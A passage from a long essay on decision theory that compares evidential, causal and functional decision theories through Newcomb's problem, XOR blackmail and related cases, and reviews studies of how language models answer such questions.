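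The post also offers no principle from which a reader could derive the model's next answer. One commenter objected that the procedure would fail on problems unlike those in the training data. Another replied that the same is true of every theory discovered so far. That may be right, but a formula's failures are easier to foresee. Anyone can calculate that FDT takes the box with the bomb and reject the rule for that reason before using it. The only way to learn Claude's answer to a new problem is to ask, and its answer to one problem gives little idea of its answer to the next.

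### 537 questions

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a much larger test, a dataset of questions about reasoning in Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models' results on such tests, Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and the vast majority are original. They are therefore much better held-out cases than Newcomb's problem.

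Of the 537 questions, 407 are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers. A typical one describes a scenario and asks what CDT would recommend. If the scenario were Newcomb's problem, the correct answer would be to take both boxes, and even a convinced one-boxer should give that answer.

The other 130 are attitude questions, which ask what the model favours and have no agreed answers. One cites a 2013 survey of Less Wrong users in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and asks whether, given this, the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT. Researchers record which theory each answer fits but do not mark answers right or wrong.

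Some attitude questions measure attitude poorly. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about another Anthropic model, quotes one in which an AI assistant checking a programmer's work notices that the program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. The model answered "No" all four times, which the scoring counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could easily think no warning was necessary.

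*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. Random guessing would get 40%. A second expert checked every answer, so the highest possible score should be at or near 100%. If the 407 questions were a random sample of their kind, this score would put the model's error rate on new questions of that kind below 5%.

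This is good evidence that Fable 5 can apply the named theories to Newcomb-like problems it hasn't seen, but it is not evidence for VDT. Each capability question specifies a theory for the model to apply, whereas under VDT the model chooses without being given one. The attitude questions are closer to VDT, but nobody can say what would count as a high score on them. Even a perfect score on the capability questions wouldn't show which theory is correct, because it requires applying all of them equally well. It also wouldn't show that the model follows any of them when making its own choices.

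Cooper and colleagues also test whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones. This is closer to what the commenter on VDT wanted when they asked for reasons. They compare each model's ratings of 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and the study of AI risk with ratings by human experts. The best models still score well below the estimated ceiling on this test. Models are evidently better at identifying what each theory recommends than at judging the arguments for and against it.

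### Skill and the leaning towards EDT

Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that the models that answered the most capability questions correctly also tended to give EDT's answer rather than CDT's on attitude questions. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models. Giving a model more computation for reasoning raised both its capability and its agreement with EDT.

The leaning may really be towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT sided with CDT, and it chose that answer ten times. FDT therefore fits 100 of the 102 choices and EDT fits 92, with the whole difference coming from those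 12. No expert had labelled the FDT answers, so these counts depend on the model's own reading of the theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that when asked more directly, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

If the models that understand the theories best reject CDT, that is weaker evidence against CDT than agreement among independent experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping bodies of text and their developers trained them in similar ways. The same research note shows that training can shift a model's leaning without giving it any new argument.

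The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt, scored each reply by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight replies cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore pushes the model towards defecting, even though each reply would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all 16 defected.

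After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way. The training rewarded defection in one kind of game, which is no reason to think CDT is correct. A model's leaning towards EDT or FDT could have an equally irrelevant cause.

### Rewording the problem

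A decision rule's choice depends only on the decision problem, not on how the problem is described. So if a language model chooses different acts when given two descriptions of the same problem, it isn't following a decision rule.

Ordinary rewording often makes little difference to what a language model chooses. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in games that set morality against profit, and paraphrasing the instructions changed the results by about two percentage points on average. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave several models 12 wordings of a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the models could reason before answering and the payoffs favoured one act, the wording made a statistically detectable difference in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

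Describing the same odds as losses instead of gains has a much larger effect, as it does in people. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), this change shifted the advice of all seven models tested. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios in a conversational style for three of the models, and the average shift stayed the same. A model's advice can therefore be stable under paraphrase and still change in response to a difference that standard decision rules treat as irrelevant. The effect may depend on the scenario around the numbers. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) presented such choices to GPT-4o and o3 as pure mathematics, and both models were indifferent between the equivalent options every time.

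None of those four studies used Newcomb-like problems. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, where they gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, as EDT would suggest. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 fit neither theory. It cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

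Wording also mattered here. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three models that almost always defected in the plain game sometimes cooperated when the researchers told them that a similarity score was unavailable. The cooperation rates are rough estimates because each setting had only ten trials.

After Kimi was trained on the twin prisoner's dilemma, its answers were inconsistent in a more obvious way. When asked whether cooperating in that game is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20. But it returned to its old verdict when asked whether Less Wrong, where most people favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, and never answered yes in 20 attempts.

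### Changing the payoffs

A change in the payoffs is harder to assess, because sometimes the answer ought to change. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven models about Newcomb's problem, and all of them chose one box. The author then asked whether they would still do so if the million-dollar prize were only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time and calculated:

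- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Grok arrived at nearly the same figures and still took one box. The author considers Grok the more principled of the two, because a model that switches can't have been reasoning from principle. But EDT and FDT would both switch here. By Lewis's formula, EDT now favours one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Taking one box against a 99% predictor goes against all three standard rules.

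Claude Opus 4.5 also stayed with one box, but it compared $1,001 with $1,000, which are the right figures for a predictor that never errs. The question hadn't specified the predictor's accuracy. Given what each model assumed, EDT therefore recommends both DeepSeek's switch and Claude's unchanged answer, but not Grok's answer. Counting how many models changed their answers would not have shown this. Working out when the answer should change requires a rule such as EDT, and VDT doesn't supply one.

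## Right answers reached by reasoning that fails elsewhere

One advantage of a written rule over a language model is that anyone can follow the reasoning behind its answer and try the same reasoning on other problems. This matters because a good result can come from a process that would fail in slightly different conditions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example from engineering. Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates natural selection to try to evolve an oscillating circuit. The program instead turned tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. In a room without computers, it would presumably have produced nothing.

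Decision rules can also recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem for different reasons. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) compares three. An agent following EDT takes one box because doing so is good news about its contents. An agent following FDT takes one box because the prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure. An agent following Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory takes one box because she would have wanted to bind herself to do so at the start of her life, before anyone made a prediction. Someone who thinks one-boxing is correct will judge all three rules right on this case, although their reasons lead to different acts in other cases.

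### XOR blackmail

Many one-boxers welcome EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, but Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that EDT's success there does not generalise. XOR blackmail is the case that best isolates the problem. ("XOR", short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true.) Soares and Fallenstein devised the original version, about a company scandal, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites.

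An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
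- the house has termites, and she will not pay

The letter arrives. Nobody is threatening her, since the predictor did not put the termites there and will not remove them if she pays.

Under EDT she compares the probability of termites given each act. If she has the letter and pays, there are no termites. If she has the letter and refuses, there are. So:

- paying: −$1,000
- refusing: −$1,000,000

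She therefore pays. The rumour's credibility makes no difference to this calculation, and she would pay any sum up to $1,000,000.

The reasoning is the same as in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing costs the agent $1,000 and raises the probability of a full box from 1% to 99%. Paying costs her $1,000 and lowers the probability of termites from 100% to 0%. In both cases the large sum depends on something she can no longer affect, and under EDT she gives up $1,000 for good news about it.

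Comparing an agent that would pay with one that would refuse shows how much this habit costs. Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

| | Disposed to pay | Disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (probability p) | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites (probability 1 − p) | letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

The average losses are:

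- disposed to pay: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- disposed to refuse: p × $1,000,000

Being disposed to pay costs an extra $1,000(1 − *p*) on average and prevents no damage. If *p* is 10%, the payer loses $100,900 on average and the refuser loses $100,000. The gap is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original, where the demand is for $100 million and a $150 million scandal has a probability of 0.4%. In that version, the payer loses $100.2 million on average and the refuser loses $0.6 million.

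An evidentialist can reply that these averages include people who never get a letter, but this agent has one. Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She knows she is in this group, and a decision rule should take into account everything she knows. On this view, she may regret being the kind of person who pays, but paying is right once the letter has come. EDT would have recommended binding herself beforehand to refuse, if she could have, because doing so would have been no evidence of termites and would have saved her $1,000(1 − p) on average.

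The reply is consistent and its figures are correct, but the predictor sent the letter only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. The payers who received it are better off because their houses are sound, and their payment buys them nothing. Many causal theorists take a similar position on Newcomb's problem, saying that it is good to be a one-boxer but right to take both boxes when choosing. A one-boxer who finds that position unconvincing will have trouble defending the payment.

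CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but for different reasons. Under CDT, the agent holds fixed whatever her act doesn't cause. If her house has termites, she imagines paying and still having both the letter and the termites. The letter would then be false, although the predictor never errs. Under FDT, she imagines that if her decision function returned "pay", the predictor would not have sent a letter to an infested house, but the termites would be there either way.

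Yudkowsky and Soares regard the impossible scenario that CDT relies on as a sign of trouble on other problems, and Soares and Fallenstein give an example. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly may plant a computer virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will plant it only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is in place, an agent following CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and plants the virus. An agent expected to refuse would never have faced the demand. CDT gives an answer to XOR blackmail that most people accept, but it does so by ignoring the connection between the agent's choice and an earlier prediction, and in this case ignoring that connection exposes the agent to blackmail.

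### The tickle defence

The smoking lesion is the other case in which EDT seems to give up a benefit to get good news. Evidentialists answer it with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The "tickle" is the agent's craving, which already gives her the same evidence about the lesion that smoking would.

Let C be cancer and T whatever the agent notices about her own desires. The defence needs the following equation to hold:

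P(C | smoke, T) = P(C | refrain, T)

When it does, statisticians say that T screens off the act from the cancer, which means that once she knows T, her act tells her nothing more. Suppose that everyone with the lesion feels a craving and nobody else does, and that she feels it. Her probability of cancer is then 0.99 whichever act she chooses, and her expected utilities under EDT are:

- smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000
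- refraining: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So she smokes, as she would under CDT. But with these stakes, the two probabilities of cancer have to be almost exactly equal. If they still differ by *g* after she has taken her feelings into account, refraining is worth $1,000,000 × *g* as good news and costs her $1,000, so EDT recommends refraining whenever *g* is more than 0.001. The defence therefore fails if her probability of cancer is 50% given that she refrains and 50.2% given that she smokes.

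Eells argued that a rational agent always has a suitable tickle. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains that this argument assumes a hidden cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best, and that she believes this. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, she therefore already knows everything she could learn about the cause from her act. Huttegger models deliberation as her gradually absorbing this evidence, and concludes that EDT and CDT then conflict only when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

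In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz (2021) doubts that a rational agent must know her own desires. Decision theory requires her to choose the act that is best given her beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to report them. Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders, suggests that she would learn her desires by noticing, as she deliberates, that she is deciding to smoke. Schwarz replies that smoking remains bad news while she is still undecided. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and EDT can no longer evaluate refraining because she gives it a probability of zero.

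Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a gene that causes cancer and, separately, an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they all smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it. She slightly prefers smoking to refraining, but cares much more about avoiding cancer. If she refrains, she can be confident that she doesn't have the gene, so EDT recommends refraining. The story looks coherent to Schwarz, though he is not fully convinced that it is.

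The defence also creates a problem for one-boxers. In Huttegger's example, the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, José Luis Bermúdez thinks that any realistic version of the problem would be like this, because the agent could find out what the predictor based the prediction on. A supporter who credits EDT with recommending both one-boxing and smoking must therefore explain why self-knowledge removes the evidence that a choice provides in the smoking problem but not in Newcomb's problem.

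No tickle can help in XOR blackmail. Whatever the agent notices about herself,

P(termites | pay, letter, T) = 0 and P(termites | refuse, letter, T) = 1

because the letter is certainly true and its truth ties the termites to the act itself. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. She also pays under a further test that some evidentialists add, which requires an act to look best on the assumption that one has decided on it. The only escape is for her to be certain beforehand that she will refuse, so that EDT has no score for paying. That would require someone else to work out the right act and persuade her that she was going to do it.

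### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", like that of an ostrich that hides its head to avoid seeing danger. Isaacs and Levinstein think that he was right about EDT but chose a poor example. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but not for the sake of the news, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that an agent is managing the news.

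EDT's defenders reasonably argue that an agent who wants to know how well off she will be if she performs an act should consider only possibilities in which she performs it, and conditional probabilities describe exactly those. Ahmed adds that EDT does not recommend tampering with one's beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, because taking the pill is no evidence that anything is fantastic.

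EDT can also recommend avoiding information for a sensible purpose. Suppose that the experimenters in Newcomb's problem will reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays them $1. An agent who follows EDT would take both boxes once she knew what was inside, and a good predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty. So she pays the dollar to ensure that she will take only one box. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that she gets something for her money, since she prevents a later choice that she already regards as a mistake.

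That excuse doesn't apply to their own case. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether John will go free or be tortured. He then spends two rounds in a cell and sees a light in each. If he is going to be tortured, the light is red with probability 90% and green with probability 10%. If he is going free, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

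EDT recommends paying, even though paying cannot change the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the odds in a version where one light is bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two experiences are alike. Suppose 4,000 prisoners never pay, another 4,000 always pay on seeing red, and the captors torture 2,000 in each group. Of those who never pay, 2,000 see a dim red light, and the captors torture 1,800 of them, or 90%. Among those who pay, the rigged machine adds 90 dim red lights for prisoners who will be tortured and 90 for prisoners who will go free, so 2,180 see a dim red light, and the captors torture 1,890 of them, or about 86.7%. A red light is therefore slightly weaker evidence of torture for a payer, but only because payers see more false alarms. If avoiding torture matters enough to John, then under EDT he should pay a dollar to lower the probability by about three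 percentage points.

This case is cleaner than XOR blackmail in some respects. It involves no predictor, only a man who knows that he would act the same way twice. Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence does not apply, since the choice itself matters rather than any feeling that comes before it. They grant that EDT would plausibly give a different answer if it required John's choice to look best on the assumption that he had made it, but they are sceptical of that requirement because in some problems it rules out every available act. An evidentialist could also accept that John should pay, though it is hard to see what John could think he had gained by paying.

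### Resolutions made in advance

Some one-boxers rely on neither EDT nor FDT. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. The one-boxers argued instead that committing oneself to one-boxing would make it likely that the predictor filled the box.

In 1990, Edward McClennen built a theory of rational choice around commitments of this sort, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if, when the time comes, she would otherwise prefer to do something else. In his account, rationality is "a positive capacity, not a liability".

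Suppose the agent learns about Newcomb's problem the day before the predictor studies her. If she resolves to take one box and will keep to it, the predictor will very probably notice and fill the box. Her expected payoff is then $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she plans to take both. Because her resolution helps cause the prediction, even CDT recommends resolving to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. An agent following CDT would accept an offer to bind her to one-boxing before the prediction, but would reject an offer to bind her not to smoke, because not smoking would do nothing to prevent cancer.

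Suppose instead that she first hears of the problem when she is standing in front of the boxes. A resolution would now come too late to influence the predictor. If she makes resolutions for their effects, she has no reason to make this one, so she takes both boxes and probably leaves with $1,000. The problem, including the predictor's accuracy, is the same as before except that she heard of it later. A causal theorist will find nothing wrong with this, but someone who thinks one-boxing is right because the choice and the prediction are so closely connected should find it disturbing, since the connection is just as close when nobody has warned her.

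It is also doubtful that the forewarned agent has answered the original question. Greene cites Meacham's point that the available acts partly define a decision problem, so an agent who can bind herself beforehand faces a different problem. Schwarz adds that an agent who has truly bound herself makes no decision in front of the boxes and only carries out her plan.

Resoluteness is supposed to differ from binding because the other option stays open. Andreou sets out a resulting challenge in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022). Commitment can seem redundant if the agent prefers the option she committed to, and irrational if she doesn't. In front of the boxes, a resolute agent who reasons as a causal theorist knows that she would get $1,000 more by taking both, whatever the predictor did. Her resolution has already brought its benefit or failed to, so keeping it now only costs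 her money. In an earlier essay, as Gallow describes it, Andreou asks whether rationality could ever require someone to bring about an outcome she likes less than another available to her.

Andreou thinks that resoluteness, the ability to stick to a less attractive option, is sometimes necessary for cooperation and self-control. A person saving for retirement may prefer every month to spend a small sum now and put off saving. If she gives in every time, she ends up without the pension she wanted all along. But even a good argument for resolute saving does not by itself support resolute one-boxing, because each contribution adds to the pension, while leaving the $1,000 behind adds nothing to a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty.

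A resolute chooser could try to treat the warned and unwarned cases alike by following the plan she would have made if she had thought about the problem in time. Cohesive decision theory works roughly like this, and it recommends one-boxing in both. Wolfgang Spohn has similarly suggested that people should bind themselves to one-boxing in case they ever meet the predictor. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box if and only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but those who would two-box in the original collect $1,001,000 and those who would one-box collect $1,000. A commenter on the post replied that people constantly offer or withhold trust according to how they expect someone to behave, while vengeful demons are rare. That is a fair point about human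 life, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which problem an agent is more likely to meet.

### Keeping the reason fixed

The critics in these disputes all identify the reason behind an answer, change features of the story that shouldn't matter if the reason is a good one, and check whether the same reason still gives an answer that looks right. With EDT they can state the reason exactly. An agent following EDT will give something up whenever the good news from doing so is worth more to her, even if she has no influence over what the news is about. The same reasoning applies in another, very different case from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck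 her, so EDT recommends taking the $1.

| Problem | EDT's choice | Cost of the choice | What it is good news about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | $1,000 | a full box: 99% instead of 1% |
| Smoking lesion, without a tickle | refrain | $1,000 | cancer: 1% instead of 99% |
| XOR blackmail | pay | $1,000 | termites: 0% instead of 100% |
| John's red light | pay | $1 | torture: 86.7% instead of 90% |
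| Cosmic ray | take $1 | $99 | a ray: almost 0% instead of almost 100% |

Many people accept evidential decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take one box, but reject its answers to other problems, such as paying the blackmailer in XOR blackmail. If they are right, the value of the news can't justify one-boxing, though one-boxing may still be correct for another reason. A supporter of functional decision theory (FDT) will say that the difference between the two problems matters, because the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on how the agent decides and the termite infestation in XOR blackmail doesn't.

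Asking people about a second problem can also reveal why they answered the first as they did. Schwarz asked his students about the transparent Newcomb problem, where EDT recommends taking both boxes but a commitment to one-boxing would still make a full box likely. After some discussion, many of the students who one-box in the ordinary problem agreed that their reasoning supported one-boxing in the transparent one too. So their answer to the ordinary problem matched EDT's, but it didn't support EDT's reason for that answer.

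This finds a rule's mistakes more efficiently than trying it on random problems, because the reasoning indicates where to look. It doesn't work on the lookup table, which has no reasoning to hold fixed. It can be used against theories other than EDT. A review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* reports that he defends one-boxing partly by describing similar cases in which he thinks the corresponding choice is rational, and critics of FDT argue the same way with the Bomb. All these arguments depend on a judgment about the new case, and a theorist who is content to pay the $1,000 for the letter will see no mistake.

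Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, thinks the many strange and poorly generalising recommendations of CDT and EDT point to "big holes" in the current understanding of how decision-making works, including what makes a decision right. He says AI safety researchers study decision theory mainly for this reason, and were never chiefly worried that someone would build CDT into a machine by mistake. The failures are some evidence for his view, since EDT and CDT go wrong in opposite directions and patches such as the tickle defence repair only some of the cases. But a committed causal theorist would deny that CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem at all, and would see a hole only in EDT.

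## Whether verdicts on cases can justify a rule

The argument for trusting a rule with a perfect record assumes that the accepted verdicts are correct. But there is no answer key to check them against, and theorists reject each other's verdicts on cases such as XOR blackmail and Newcomb's problem.

Agreement among experts would give the verdicts some authority, but experts disagree about Newcomb's problem, the most famous test case. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone he asked found the answer "perfectly clear and obvious", though they split almost evenly over what it was. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 professional philosophers answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of these, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and most of the rest gave some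 other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

Argument doesn't seem to be reducing philosophers' disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, compared responses from similar departments in 2009 and 2020. Counting people who skipped the question, one-boxers went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%.

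Specialists are less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. This may be because people who study the arguments closely come to see that two-boxing is right, or because people who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become decision theorists. The survey can't separate these explanations. Less Wrong users, many of whom also know the arguments well, heavily favoured one box in their 2013 survey.

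Verdicts can also depend on things that are clearly not reasons, such as the order of the questions. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Among those who wouldn't push the man, 84% would divert the trolley if they were asked about that first, but only 67% would if they were asked about the footbridge first. The researchers checked every pair of questions in the survey and found only one other order effect of comparable statistical significance. The trolley effect is therefore a reason to distrust verdicts on trolleys more than verdicts on Newcomb's problem.

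### Details the story leaves out

Some of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem may come from people imagining different problems. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older polls of the public, in which 74%, 89% and 65% of respondents took one box. Most participants in the paper's own first study did the same. Its second study did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction, and most participants took both boxes. Someone who thinks her choice will put the million in the box doesn't disagree with CDT, which would also recommend one-boxing if that were true.

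The same researchers tested whether two-boxers think as causal theorists do. A causal theorist would take both boxes, but if she had forgotten her choice, she would hope to learn that she had taken only one, because one-boxers are usually rich. The two-boxers in the study did not distinguish between good news and a good choice in this way. They gave CDT's answer without an important part of the reasoning that causal theorists use to defend it.

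Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works, which the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't explain. An ordinary human predictor could sort participants into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and look up how often people in each category have taken one box. This method might be only moderately accurate, but that is enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. Neal thinks that anyone who pictures this arrangement clearly will see that she should take both boxes.

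A case is a real Newcomb's problem only if the participant knows nothing about herself that changes how far she should trust the prediction, given her choice. This condition is easy to break by accident. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hefer and Viger 2019) defends one-boxing with a story about an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant's classmates scoff at one-boxing, and she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty, since she knew how philosophy students choose. That makes her problem more like the transparent version, where EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

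A nearly perfect predictor would be very different. Neal argues that it could succeed only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. On the view that a mind consists in the functions a brain carries out, the simulation would be conscious too, and someone thinking about the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares only about what the real participant takes home. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

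0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT and EDT both recommend one box here, so this version can't be a test between them.

Neal's view of the realistic version is also a verdict on a case, and a convinced evidentialist will reject it. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes against a predictor who was right 60% of the time, while Neal suspects many would take only one. But Neal's broader point doesn't depend on that verdict. The usual story describes several decision problems at once, so a theorist who says a rule gets the case wrong may be thinking of a different problem from the one the rule's supporter was solving.

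### The method of cases

Philosophers in other fields have a similar dispute about what they call the method of cases. Cohnitz, in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, quotes Joel Pust's definition, under which contradicting an intuition about a hypothetical case counts against a theory, at least at first sight. Pust includes Newcomb's problem among his examples. Kagan (2001) observes in *Thinking about Cases* that in ethics, people use cases to test general theories, refine principles and persuade opponents.

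The simplest defence of using verdicts on cases to justify a rule treats a person's judgement about a case as evidence, like a weather forecast. If a meteorologist is usually right, her prediction of rain is evidence of rain, even for people who haven't seen her data. But anyone can check whether she is usually right by comparing her past forecasts with the weather. Maynes (2021), in *The Method(s) of Cases*, cites Robert Cummins's objection that nobody can check philosophical judgements this way, because we have no independent access to what they are about.

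A case can show how two theories differ without requiring any intuition about which is correct. Cohnitz gives an example from physics. If the sun suddenly exploded, the earth would leave its orbit at once according to Newton's theory, and about eight minutes later according to Einstein's. Newcomb's problem shows the difference between EDT and CDT in the same way, which may explain why it has stayed useful without an agreed answer. But counting a rule's answer in its favour requires an independent judgement that the answer is correct.

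Even then, the judgement needn't be decisive. Maynes describes Ned Block's argument against the theory that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right functions. Block imagined the people of China jointly carrying out the functions of a single brain, and thought it absurd that the group as a whole would have experiences. He held that the absurdity counts against the theory only if nobody can explain it away and there is no good independent reason to believe the theory. By that standard, paying the letter-writer in XOR blackmail is a serious problem for EDT only to the extent that the other arguments for EDT are weak.

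Kagan suggests that people who disagree about moral cases may be like groups who each claim to see some colours that the others can't, rather than one side simply being blind to something the other can see. The comparison suits Newcomb's problem well. One-boxers respond to the connection between the choice and the prediction, and two-boxers to the fact that the money is already in place. Each side thinks the other is giving weight to something irrelevant, and more confidence on either side won't settle who is right.

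### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni (2026) raises a more basic objection in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the verdicts. He imagines a friend who plays a new dice game at a casino because it seems obvious that he should. The friend doesn't know the odds, but concludes that he will probably win, since that would make playing sensible. This is backwards, because the odds should be his reason for playing. If he knew he was paying $1 for an even chance of $3, he could justify playing by the average gain of 50 cents.

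DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists often make the friend's mistake. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reasons are considerations about the situation that make an act worth choosing.
2. To judge that one should choose an act is only to claim that there are decisive reasons for it.
3. If the judgement is justified, those reasons justify it, and having the intuition adds nothing to them.
4. So an intuition in favour of an act can't directly justify choosing it, or justify a rule that recommends it.
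5. Some reasons are convincing in themselves. One example is that an act would certainly have better consequences than the alternative.
6. So theorists should use intuitions about cases only to discover possible reasons, and then judge those reasons on their merits.

He applies this to two standard puzzles. Like most people, he feels strongly that one should smoke in the smoking lesion, and the reason seems to be that choosing well is not a matter of managing the news. He also feels strongly that one should cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the reason there seems to be that the twin is logically guaranteed to do the same. But cooperating for that reason also looks like managing the news, so the reasons behind his two intuitions appear to conflict.

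FDT offers a way out by identifying the agent with her decision algorithm. She is then present in both rooms, and in a sense she does bring about her twin's cooperation. DiGiovanni replies, "It seems like I'm just, well, a human." There may be good arguments for thinking of oneself as an algorithm, but wanting to cooperate isn't one. He thinks many of FDT's supporters, including Soares and Levinstein, adopt this view of the agent mainly because it gives the answers they want. He would first ask whether the view is plausible, and whether the case for caring about news, as EDT does, is stronger than it looked. If the view turned out to be implausible and the case for EDT held up, he might accept managing the news and revise his view of the smoking lesion.

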